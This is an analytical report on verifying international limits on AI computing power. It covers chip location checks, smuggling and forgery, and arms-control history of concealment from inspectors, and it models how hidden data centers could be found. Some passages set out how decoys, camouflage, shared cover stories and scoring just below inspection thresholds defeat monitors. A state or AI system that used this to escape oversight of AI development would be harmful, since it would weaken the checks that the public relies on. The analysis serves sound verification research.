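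A prompt reply is good evidence that a chip supposedly in Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometers away. The check reveals only a rough location, which Scher and Thiergart consider an advantage because owners may not want to disclose more. But this imprecision also makes the method much weaker against a state that hides chips in its own territory, because a secret site 20 kilometers from a declared one would produce almost the same delay.

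The other main weakness is that someone could extract the secret key and fake the replies, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would need better protection against tampering. They suggest building this into new chips or adding a secure processor beside existing ones. Hardware is slow to replace, so a design that is safe today might still be in use when attackers have much more capable AI to help them break it.

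A chip that stops replying may also still be in use, since a training run inside one building needs no internet connection, or it may be broken, unplugged or stolen. The check is useful only if someone follows up, for example by requiring the owner to hand over the chip.

American law does not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to detect diversion of advanced chips. It allows several methods, including inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include the act in the annual defense bill.

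The choice of method would matter a great deal. A company's own statement would offer little more assurance than the false end-user claim in the Supermicro case. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, so a violator would have time to prepare. The alleged sticker-swapping just before the Commerce Department's visit supports that objection. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

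The chip industry has publicly questioned whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

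Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data center owners monitor their chips, including their location. It could help an honest company notice a theft. A smuggler would not install it, so to be useful in a treaty it would have to be compulsory and hard to remove.

### What AI adds to forgery and auditing

The Justice Department's account of the Supermicro case mentions no AI-generated documents. The alleged scheme moved very large quantities of AI chips using false records, copied hardware and a man pretending to work for a law firm, so the forgers apparently did not need AI to deceive a company's compliance team.

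AI would mainly make such schemes cheaper to run and easier to keep consistent. With AI writing the invoices and emails, one person might manage dozens of front companies, each buying too few chips to attract attention. A canceled order would matter less if another front company was ready to place it the same day. Auditors would also lose some warning signs, such as clumsy language and dates that don't match.

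However, AI cannot supply the missing servers. A company that claims to run $2.5 billion worth of hardware needs buildings, cooling and tens of megawatts of power, and auditors can ask the utility and the landlord about them. A forger controls the front company's papers but usually not the records of the utility, the shipping line or a foreign customs service. If smuggling explains the gap between the Malaysian and Chinese trade figures, the traders falsified only one country's records.

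Software can search for such contradictions much faster than people can. It could compare each buyer's orders with its electricity supply, or flag serial numbers that appear in two places and property companies that buy AI chips. Much of C4ADS's work with procurement notices and company registers was this kind of cross-checking. Nobody appears to have tested AI auditors against AI forgers on realistic trade records, so claims about whether AI helps auditors or forgers more are guesses.

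Tracing chips would produce fewer false alarms than searching satellite images, because few companies buy AI chips in bulk. But a mismatch in the count doesn't prove wrongdoing. Megaspeed's missing chips could have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted, and auditors would have to look for them before anyone made an accusation.

The best defense against dummy servers at the warehouse is for an auditor to turn on a random sample of machines and have the chips sign a fresh random number. This test doesn't involve AI, and a non-working copy cannot pass it, however it is labeled. The test also catches chips with swapped serial numbers, provided that the register contains each chip's key and nobody has extracted it.

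### Chips made in China

These methods are all weakest for chips that never leave the country where they were made. A Chinese processor can go from a domestic fab to a domestic server maker and then to a state data center without crossing a border. No foreign customs service records the shipment, and no American company audits the buyer.

Outsiders therefore have to estimate Chinese production from the equipment and materials that go into it. High-bandwidth memory is probably the scarcest part now, so its supply is a better guide to the number of finished AI chips than the number of processors is. It will become a less reliable guide as Chinese companies make more of their own memory. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, has also obtained processors made abroad through proxies, which an estimate based on Chinese factories would miss.

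China's domestic chip production is fairly small for now. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that planned sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would supply about four times as much computing power as the country could manufacture in a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources, including chips that its companies rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range spans three million H100-equivalents, more than the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten leave untraced worldwide.

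Inspectors at Chinese fabs and packaging plants could replace these estimates with counts, but only from the day they arrived. They would have to reconstruct earlier production from factory records that the Chinese government could have altered. Electricity use, deliveries of wafers and memory, and interviews with staff might expose a large discrepancy in those records. A few thousand chips missing from several years of output would be much harder to find, but that many would be enough for a violation under the strictest draft treaty.

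## What arms control shows about concealment from monitors

Nuclear inspectors have also had to reconstruct past production from a government's own records and search for undeclared buildings. Some of the governments they inspected had strong reasons to cheat, large budgets and years to prepare. Those cases are better evidence of what a determined government would do than the behavior of chip smugglers, or of companies that were not hiding anything.

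But the historical record is biased toward failed concealment. Amrom Katz, an American expert on aerial reconnaissance, pointed out that the United States had never found anything the Soviet Union had successfully hidden. Historians can study only concealment that failed, or that ended with a confession, a war or a public announcement.

### The rule against hiding from satellites

The term "national technical means" first appeared in an arms control agreement in 1972, in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty), according to Krepon's *National Blindness & National Technical Means* (2010). The treaty limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles, and it gave neither side a right to inspect the other.

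Article XII of the treaty contains three rules:

1. Each side uses its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, within international law.
2. Neither side interferes with the other's sensors while they do this.
3. Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification.

The ban on interference would cover jamming a radar satellite or dazzling a camera, and the ban on concealment would cover camouflage. But under the article, neither side has to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

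The same exception could allow a lot of concealment under an AI agreement, since data centers already have roofs and some already have indoor substations. A new screen around the cooling units would be harder to excuse, although the owner might say it was meant to reduce noise.

Article XII bans concealment itself, so a monitor who finds a suspicious cover does not have to prove what is under it. The monitor does have to show that the concealment is deliberate, which can be difficult. The treaty therefore created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could discuss ambiguous activities and unintended interference. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons that the United States never ratified, specifically banned shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

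Most later nuclear treaties between the two countries repeated the protection for satellites, but few are still in force. The United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, which limited long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. China never joined any of them. An AI agreement would therefore need its own ban on interference and concealment.

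### Soviet missile tests in code

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements to its designers on the ground. American listening posts around the Soviet Union recorded these signals, known as telemetry. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) describes how analysts used the telemetry to estimate a missile's range, accuracy and lifting power.

In July 1978, the Soviet Union sent much of the telemetry from a test of its largest missile, the SS-18, in code. It used code again in a test on December 21, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). The next day, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance were in Geneva negotiating a rule on encoding telemetry. Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that Gromyko accepted an obligation in principle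 but had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification.

The compromise in SALT II let either side encrypt its telemetry except when this impeded verification. The treaty did not list the measurements that verification required, so each government could decide for itself what they were. The Reagan administration concluded that Soviet encryption broke the rule (Reagan Library, 1984). Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, citing encryption among other violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

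The listening posts still received the encrypted signals, so the United States always knew that the Soviet Union was withholding something, but not how much it mattered. Some officials in the Carter administration thought the director of the CIA, Stansfield Turner, had exaggerated the importance of the data. The START treaty of 1991 largely settled the problem by limiting encryption and requiring each side to hand over tapes of its telemetry.

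An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. Data centers encrypt their traffic for ordinary commercial reasons, so the parties could disagree about whether encryption breaks a general promise not to impede verification. Listing the records that owners must disclose would leave much less room for disagreement.

### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only along a country's borders, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help guide defensive missiles over a large area. In July 1983, an American satellite photographed a ten-story radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Builders had been working on it for several years, but clouds and long winter nights had delayed its discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

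The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, a purpose for which the treaty allowed radars anywhere. It could no longer hide the building, so from then on it relied on deception about the radar's purpose. In an internal note, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) conceded that the antenna faced into Soviet territory, contrary to the treaty. He also wrote that the Americans disputed the many explanations they had received about space tracking.

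Outsiders obtained their own evidence in 1987, when a Swedish company released a satellite photograph that appeared to support the American accusation, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported. The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988. A year later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. His admission came more than six years after a satellite first found the radar.

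With daily commercial images, an open building site of this size would probably no longer go unphotographed for years, but the argument over its purpose could still take six years. The antenna's direction, visible from above, contradicted the Soviet explanation, whereas no visible feature of a data center shows whether its chips are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Six years would also be far too slow, since many of the training runs that the draft treaties would ban take days or months.

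### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the facilities Iraq had declared, but Iraq ran a secret weapons program in adjacent buildings that the inspectors did not inspect. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, according to Mauricio Baker's 2023 review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

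The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 report by American scientific advisers, gives intelligence agencies more credit. It notes considerable evidence of the program during the 1980s and says that the American-led coalition identified and destroyed key facilities during the war. But inspectors later found that the program was larger than anyone had believed.

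The two accounts are compatible if the agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed much of what it was doing to get one. Similarly, an informant might reveal that a secret AI project exists without knowing how many chips it has, and monitors would need that number to judge how far the project could get.

### India's test preparations

In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and the test did not take place. But the confrontation also gave India a better idea of what the satellites could see.

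When India prepared to test nuclear devices again in 1998, its teams did much of the work at night and left little visible change by day. The United States learned of the May 11 explosions when India announced them. An official US review led by retired admiral David Jeremiah blamed analysts' assumptions as well as Indian secrecy. The newly elected ruling party had openly promised to make India a nuclear power, but analysts did not expect it to act so soon.

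India had joined neither the NPT nor the treaty banning all nuclear tests, so it was not cheating. But the case shows that a state can hide brief work that leaves few traces, even at a site that satellites already watch. The National Academies note that American agencies had also missed the preparations for India's first test, in 1974, even though they knew India could carry one out at any time.

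A data center would be harder to conceal this way because it leaves traces for as long as it runs. But if monitors published a thermal image to win support for an inspection, the owner of the next hidden site would see which vents had exposed this one.

### How well inspection systems have worked

Baker compared the track records of three kinds of nuclear agreement: the NPT and similar treaties, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each category, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, although weaker, earlier systems did fail.

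The worst failures were in the IAEA's original safeguards. They protected declared nuclear material well, and no state is known to have tried to divert enough for a weapon from a safeguarded facility. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the safeguards missed. The negotiators had partly expected intelligence agencies to find such sites, and had considered wide-ranging inspections politically unacceptable.

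After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples. In Iran, samples from three undeclared locations contained particles of processed uranium. The agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. It can also be slow to reach conclusions. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

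The clean record of the stronger inspection systems is encouraging, but few states have tried to cheat under them. Baker found almost no known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol, with Iran the one exception. Even a system that had caught three out of three serious attempts at cheating could have a true miss rate above 60%. Attempts may be rare because the inspections deter cheating, or because the states most likely to cheat never accepted them.

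The original safeguards look better when judged by whether members acquired nuclear weapons. Seven states pursued them while belonging to the NPT, and none acquired them while still a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb. Secret weapons programs may therefore go unnoticed for years and still come to light, or end, before they succeed, but a hidden AI cluster would need far less time to achieve its purpose.

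Monitors have also alleged violations on doubtful evidence. In 1984, the Reagan administration concluded that the Soviet Union had "likely" exceeded a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. Almost 40 years later, Baker found no clear case of anyone violating a test ban. In 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which gave both governments better data for judging such claims.

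### How much could stay hidden

The National Academies tried to estimate how much nuclear material a state could leave out of its declaration without arousing suspicion. They considered a state with 100 tons, and assumed inspectors could estimate the total to within 2 tons with 95% confidence. The inspectors would object only if the state declared less than the bottom of their range.

The report gives the chance of escaping notice for 0.4 tons. The other figures in the table are calculated from the same assumptions.

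| Amount hidden (tons) | Chance that the accounts raise no alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5% |

A cheater who wants to be confident of escaping notice can therefore hide only about a fifth of the 2 tons. On this basis, the National Academies judged that Russia or the United States could conceal enough material for several hundred weapons. They estimated that Britain, France and China could conceal enough for one or two dozen, and India, Pakistan and Israel enough for one or two at most. These figures cover only detection through accounting, and spies and satellites would make hiding riskier.

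The largest nuclear programs have the most room to cheat because a small percentage error in their accounts is a large amount of material. Even a country's own records may not match its stockpile. The United States had 2.8 tons less plutonium than its records implied, a gap the report attributes to errors in measurement and record-keeping. By the IAEA's standard of 8 kilograms for a first weapon, 2.8 tons is enough for 350 weapons.

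South Africa is the most favorable case for verification. It had built only six weapons and dismantled them voluntarily, and it gave inspectors its production records and access to former staff. Even so, the inspectors could account for its highly enriched uranium only to within about 25 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

The same arithmetic would apply to computing power. If a country had 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors knew the total to within 2%, the country could leave 40,000 undeclared with a 94% chance of raising no alarm. If those chips ran at half their theoretical speed, they would exceed the strictest draft treaty's training limit in about seven hours.

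Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers, while plutonium passes through factories as liquids, powders and waste. The National Academies point out that if every declared weapon had a tag, finding a single untagged one would prove a violation. A complete chip register would allow the same kind of proof, but it would not help inspectors locate an unregistered chip.

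The report found that how easily new production could be detected depended on the technology. A reactor making enough plutonium for ten bombs a year would release about 250 megawatts of heat, which satellites could detect. A centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for ten bombs would use about 0.3 megawatts and resemble many commercial buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall between the two, at 10 megawatts. One with 300 would use about as much power as the centrifuge plant.

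Even so, the National Academies thought a complete secret weapons program was very unlikely to escape early detection. It would need at least several hundred people, any of whom might talk, and American intelligence had discovered every known foreign program relatively early. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out any program that was never discovered. Early discovery also did not always lead to accurate estimates. American analysts identified China's uranium plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first nuclear test in 1964, but expected it to start operating later than it did.

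### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not from seismology. Inspections were also opportunities to spy.

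The two governments did not agree on a number, and they also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where explosions were easier to detect, but still allowed them underground. Negotiators on AI could make a similar trade by limiting only very large data centers and leaving out the small ones that would require intrusive inspections. Such rules would be easier to verify but would miss training spread over smaller sites.

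Daley mainly warns that solving one verification problem can worsen another. If AI helps monitors learn more from a data center's records, they can find more violations, but they can also uncover more commercial and military secrets. That gives the owner a stronger reason to withhold the records. If negotiators protect the secrets by providing less data, some uncertainty remains, and opponents of the treaty can cite that uncertainty to demand more access.

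*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two systems that AI researchers often treat as one. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry stays civilian. Treaties such as START let each rival state check that the other's weapons stay within agreed limits. An AI agreement might need both systems, one to monitor ordinary companies and another to reassure rival governments.

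Panda and McKeon think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They also stress that definitions matter. SALT II, for example, allowed each side one new type of light long-range missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter or weight differed from an existing type by more than 5%. In 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type but called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous". An AI treaty could lead to similar disputes over whether retraining an old model counts as a new training run.

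Panda and McKeon also urge technical experts to prepare before a political opportunity appears. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. But in Iraq, the weaker system nearly failed completely before governments agreed to strengthen it.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Unlike chips, uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, but that radiation cannot guide a search of a whole country for secret sites. Instruments can detect it from stored weapons material only within about 100 meters, and shielding shortens that range. A running data center may be easier to find than a stockpile of warheads, because it gives off heat and draws power continuously, while hundreds of warheads could fit in a building the size of a house. If a state switched its chips off and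 stored them, they would be about as hard to find as the warheads.

Radiation matters more once inspectors arrive. Uranium particles can remain on a wall or in a tank after the equipment is gone, and inspectors can tell from their composition what people did there. Someone who removed the chips from a data center would leave wiring and cooling pipes, but no physical trace of the models trained there. Inspectors would need intact records or the chips themselves to learn about those models.

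An undeclared data center would be less suspicious than an undeclared nuclear facility. States rarely have a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear facility, but tens of thousands of data centers have ordinary civilian owners, some of whom might simply forget to register. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program, partly through outwardly civilian institutes, despite a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The United States publicly accused it of this in 1984, but the scale became clear only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

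Software can give a data center a new use within minutes, which is the hardest difference from earlier arms control to overcome. Nuclear negotiators faced a milder version of this problem with bombers, because similar aircraft might or might not carry long-range cruise missiles. SALT II required the types to differ visibly in ways related to what each could do, so that satellites could tell them apart. This would not work for a data center, because switching from permitted to forbidden work does not change the building.

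Inspection schedules would also have to change. The IAEA typically checks nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A forbidden training run could start and finish between two monthly visits, so monitors would need continuous measurements or records that the data center's owner could not alter afterwards.

According to Daley, some nuclear treaties rested on rough equality, with each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Daley argues that AI could be different, because if a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring and a strong reason to hide its progress.

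A secret AI project might also stay secret after it succeeded. Baker notes that states often announce their nuclear weapons, because weapons that nobody knows about cannot deter an attack or bring prestige. But a government could use a powerful AI model for years to break into foreign networks or design weapons without revealing that it had one. Historians might therefore learn about fewer secret data centers than secret nuclear programs.

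## Models of the contest between hiding and finding

The historical cases come from a time when AI helped neither side. Researchers use models to study how the contest might change as methods of hiding and finding both improve. A model can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not what AI will do.

### A race between evasion and detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modeled states that try to build nuclear weapons in secret. Their Relative Advantage Index is a simple subtraction:

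Hider's advantage at time t = P(t) − D(t)

In Allison and Herzog's model, P is a state's ability to evade detection, and D is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, but these numbers don't correspond to anything measurable. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect the common view that detection has the advantage today. They present the model as a way to organize the question, not as a forecast.

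Evasion improves smoothly, along an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is time in years and g is the growth rate. Evasion rises almost exponentially at first, then levels off just below 120. In the "Limited AI" scenario it initially doubles about every three years, as with 3D printing. In "Disruptive AI" it doubles every 25 months, the time between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In "Transformative AI" it doubles every seven months.

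Detection improves in steps, gaining 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7 to reach 59. Under a much larger program, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it instead gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 to reach 82. They argue that companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, so weapons builders benefit without paying for the research. Governments, by contrast, have usually upgraded detection methods only after a crisis.

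The model then converts the gap into a probability of detection. When the two sides are level, a secret program has a 55% chance of discovery. That rises to 98% if the detectors are 10 points ahead and falls to 12% if they are 10 points behind, but it never drops below 10%. In the model, states attempt secret programs at a rate of one every 20 years.

The table gives the chance that at least one program goes undetected within ten years. The years in which evasion overtakes detection are calculated from the model's equations.

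| Scenario | Evasion overtakes detection | Chance of an undetected program | Evasion overtakes, with moonshot | Chance, with moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Year 6.3 | 16% | Year 10.3 | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | Year 4.4 | 23% | Year 7.2 | 12% |
| Transformative AI | Year 1.1 | 33% | Year 1.4 | 32% |

In another version, states attempt secret programs up to four times as often once evasion is far ahead of detection. The chance in the Transformative scenario then rises to 76%, or 59% with the moonshot. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detectors can contain the risk if evasion improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, they expect more benefit from restricting the spread of AI capabilities and reducing states' reasons to want the weapons.

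### How much the assumptions decide

The model assumes that faster AI progress helps only the hider. Allison and Herzog discuss AI tools for sorting satellite images and trade data, but in the model, detection upgrades are the same size and arrive on the same dates in all three scenarios. The conclusion that faster AI favors hiding therefore follows from this assumption.

The ceilings matter just as much. Evasion can approach 120, while detection stops at 59 or 82, so evasion always overtakes detection eventually. Even in the case most favorable to detection, where Allison and Herzog describe the detectors as permanently ahead, their equations show evasion overtaking detection about four months after the ten-year period ends. Their sensitivity tests varied the evasion ceiling only between 100 and 140, which is always above both detection ceilings. With an evasion ceiling of 80 and the moonshot,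 the detectors would lead again from year 6 onward, even in the fastest scenario.

The 33% figure mostly reflects the assumed rate of attempts. One attempt every 20 years means an average of half an attempt per decade, and at most 90% of attempts can escape detection. Unless states try more often, better evasion cannot raise the chance of an undetected program above 36%. Allison and Herzog support the rate partly with a count of secret programs discovered since 1991, which omits any that remain undiscovered.

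One of their policy claims also conflicts with their equations. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in the equations the risk is proportional to the share of attempts that can escape detection. That share would fall only from 90% to 85%, which would reduce the expected number of undetected programs by about 6%.

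The best argument that data centers will rapidly become better at evading detection is based on efficiency rather than deception. If computation per watt improves 1.6-fold a year and the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the power needed for that capability halves about every five months. That is faster than the rate in the Transformative scenario. But neither trend would shrink a site that is already running.

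### One hidden site among 30,000 buildings

A simple calculation can help a monitor decide what to do with a list of suspicious buildings on a particular day, which an index cannot do. The numbers below are illustrative, although 30,000 is also the upper estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of data centers above 100 kilowatts worldwide.

Suppose that one of 30,000 buildings is a hidden AI data center. Software that examines satellite images has a 95% chance of flagging it and a false alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about 300 innocent buildings, so the list will have about 301 entries if the hidden site is on it. If inspectors can visit 20 sites and choose them at random from the list, their chance of finding the data center is:

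0.95 × 20 ÷ 301 = 6.3%

The software is good by most standards, but innocent buildings so outnumber hidden data centers that a 1% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than the inspectors can check. Software that caught every hidden data center but had the same false alarm rate would raise the inspectors' chance of finding one to only 6.6%. Cutting the current software's false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 61%.

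The table shows how the hider and the monitor could each change the result. The second sensor is as good as the first, and inspectors visit only sites that both sensors flag.

| Situation | Innocent sites and decoys on the list | Chance that 20 inspections find the site |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 300 | 6% |
| One sensor, camouflage halves the chance of a flag | 300 | 3% |
| One sensor, 300 decoys | 600 | 3% |
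| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 3 | 90% |
| Two sensors, second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 150 | 12% |
| Two sensors, 300 decoys fool only the first | 6 | 90% |
| Two sensors, 300 decoys fool both | 303 | 6% |

A second sensor with unrelated errors reduces the list from 301 sites to about four, so inspectors can visit all of them. They would fail only if one of the sensors had missed the data center. Decoys that fool only one sensor add few sites to the shorter list, but decoys that fool both can make it long again, so a building with real chillers and a real power load is a much more useful decoy than a rooftop pattern.

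A search for old bomb craters shows how much a second filter can help. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Study Uses AI to Estimate Unexploded Bombs from Vietnam War* reports that software found 157 of 177 real craters but also flagged 1,142 other features. A second stage removed 96% of the false alarms and lost only five real craters, raising the share of flagged features that were real from 12% to about 77%. The second stage was part of the same model rather than a separate sensor, and nobody was trying to disguise the craters.

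Decoys also carry a risk for the hider that the table leaves out. If half the sites on the list are decoys, 20 random inspections will almost certainly include several. Even if inspectors recognized only one in ten of the decoys they visited, they would have a 64% chance of identifying at least one. Under a treaty that banned deliberate concealment, that discovery could prove a violation even if the data center stayed hidden. A careful state would therefore prefer decoys with an innocent explanation, such as cold-storage warehouses that it had quietly subsidized.

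Inspectors can also do better than choosing sites at random, for example by starting with the buildings that received unusual electrical equipment or those the software scored highest. This helps only if the hider has not anticipated it. A state that knew inspectors always visited the 20 highest-scoring sites could design its data center to score slightly lower, so it makes sense to choose some sites at random.

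### Sensors that fail for the same reason

Combining methods can also reduce the chance of missing a site. Suppose that satellite images, power records and purchase records each miss 40% of hidden data centers. If their failures are independent, all three together miss only 6.4% of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). If a single countermeasure defeats all three, they can together miss up to 40%, which is no better than using one method.

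The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 20% of hidden sites have a disguise that defeats every method, and that each method independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each method still misses 40% overall, but the three together now miss about 21%. A fourth method with the same weakness would reduce this only to 20.3%, and adding more such methods could never bring it below 20%.

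A data center inside a working aluminum smelter could have this kind of disguise. The smelter would explain the building, the heat, the flat power load and the orders for transformers. The same cover story would account for both thermal and visible-light satellite images, so the two would be less independent as evidence than they seem. A former employee might still know about the data center, and a chip register might show that chips were missing.

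Monitors therefore gain most by adding methods that the same cover story would not defeat. Scher and Thiergart recommend using spies, whistleblowers, leaks and interviews to increase confidence that no secret data centers exist, and they rate these methods as feasible within a year. A loyal and isolated workforce could thwart human sources but would not hide a roof from a satellite. Sensors that differ only technically may be enough against adversarial patterns. A RAND report finds that combining sensor types, image resolutions and sampling rates reduces the danger from such patterns.

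Monitors also have to decide how many methods must agree before they inspect a site. In the next table, three independent methods each detect 60% of hidden sites, with a 1% false alarm rate. The search again covers 30,000 buildings with 20 inspections.

| Inspect a site flagged by | Chance that the hidden site is on the list | Innocent buildings on the list | Chance that 20 inspections find it |
|---|---|---|---|
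| One particular method | 60% | 300 | 4% |
| Any of the three | 94% | 891 | 2% |
| At least two of the three | 65% | 9 | 65% |
| All three | 22% | Almost none | 22% |

With only 20 inspections, following up every flag is the worst way to find the site, even though it is the most likely to put the site on the list. Requiring two methods to agree works far better. With 900 inspections, following up every flag would become the best rule, because inspectors could visit everything that any method flagged and would find the site 94% of the time. The best rule therefore depends on the number of inspections the treaty allows as well as on sensor quality.

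### Repeated observation over several years

Monitors get many chances to find a data center that runs for years. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, and the years are independent, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years.

But the years are not fully independent, because the same disguise protects the same building every year. Suppose half of all hidden sites are impossible to find with the available methods, while the other half have a 40% chance of discovery each year. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 20%, but after five years it is only 46%, and it can never exceed 50%. A long period without a discovery is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it looks, because any remaining sites may be the well-disguised ones.

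Inspections also add up over time. In the example with 301 flagged sites, inspectors who visited 20 new ones each year would have a 32% chance of finding the data center after five years and would need about 15 years to finish the list. They would also have to revisit some buildings, because a state could move chips into one after it had passed inspection.

Monitors can improve on this by changing their methods. A new kind of sensor can find sites that the old ones always missed, and a defector may come forward after a decade. A hider who designed a site around today's sensors cannot easily rebuild it for each new one. But a state that has escaped notice for five years has learned which precautions work.

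### Does AI favor hiding or finding?

Strategists have argued about hiding and finding mainly in connection with war. In the 1990s, many American commanders expected computers to make hiding nearly impossible. Admiral William Owens predicted that commanders would see "everything of military significance in the combat zone".

Several analysts now expect AI to fulfill that prediction. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) quotes the former American arms control official Rose Gottemoeller, who warns that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis could expose even mobile missiles and submarines, and James Johnson, who thinks AI could make the search for such weapons faster, cheaper and more effective. The argument is that satellites and drones already collect far more data than people can examine, so software that examines all of it will find things people miss. A New America report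 on the lessons of the war in Ukraine similarly finds that military and commercial sensors have made deception harder.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that AI could help hiders at least as much as finders. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would coordinate decoys, false signals and real equipment to confuse an enemy's sensors. They expected AI to make deception systematic. Earlier deception had been haphazard, even when it worked. The British planners who persuaded Germany to expect the 1944 invasion at Calais rather than in Normandy, for example, were largely improvising.

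Geist developed the case in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviewed. Part of the case is that an analyst who receives unreliable, contradictory reports needs a theory of which ones to ignore. Collecting more reports does not provide that theory, because they might be false too, and a faster computer does not correct a wrong theory.

Geist's other main argument comes from the mathematics of computation. Software that combines reports from many sensors has to work out which reports describe the same object. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their reports, and the number grows rapidly as objects and sensors are added. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues including Geist (2026) uses the same argument, according to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. This matching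 problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and a hider can add decoys to make the cases harder.

Lin finds the argument important but points out two limits. It applies to the worst possible cases, which a commander may never face. Approximate answers are also often much easier to compute than perfect ones, and may be good enough.

The mathematical argument is much weaker when the target is a building. Mobile launchers are hard to track because they move between observations, so software must decide whether today's vehicle is the same as yesterday's. A data center stays in one place, so its images can be matched by their coordinates. Matching is a problem with chips, however, when investigators try to connect invoices, shipments and front companies that use different names. AI can also add false entries most easily to these records.

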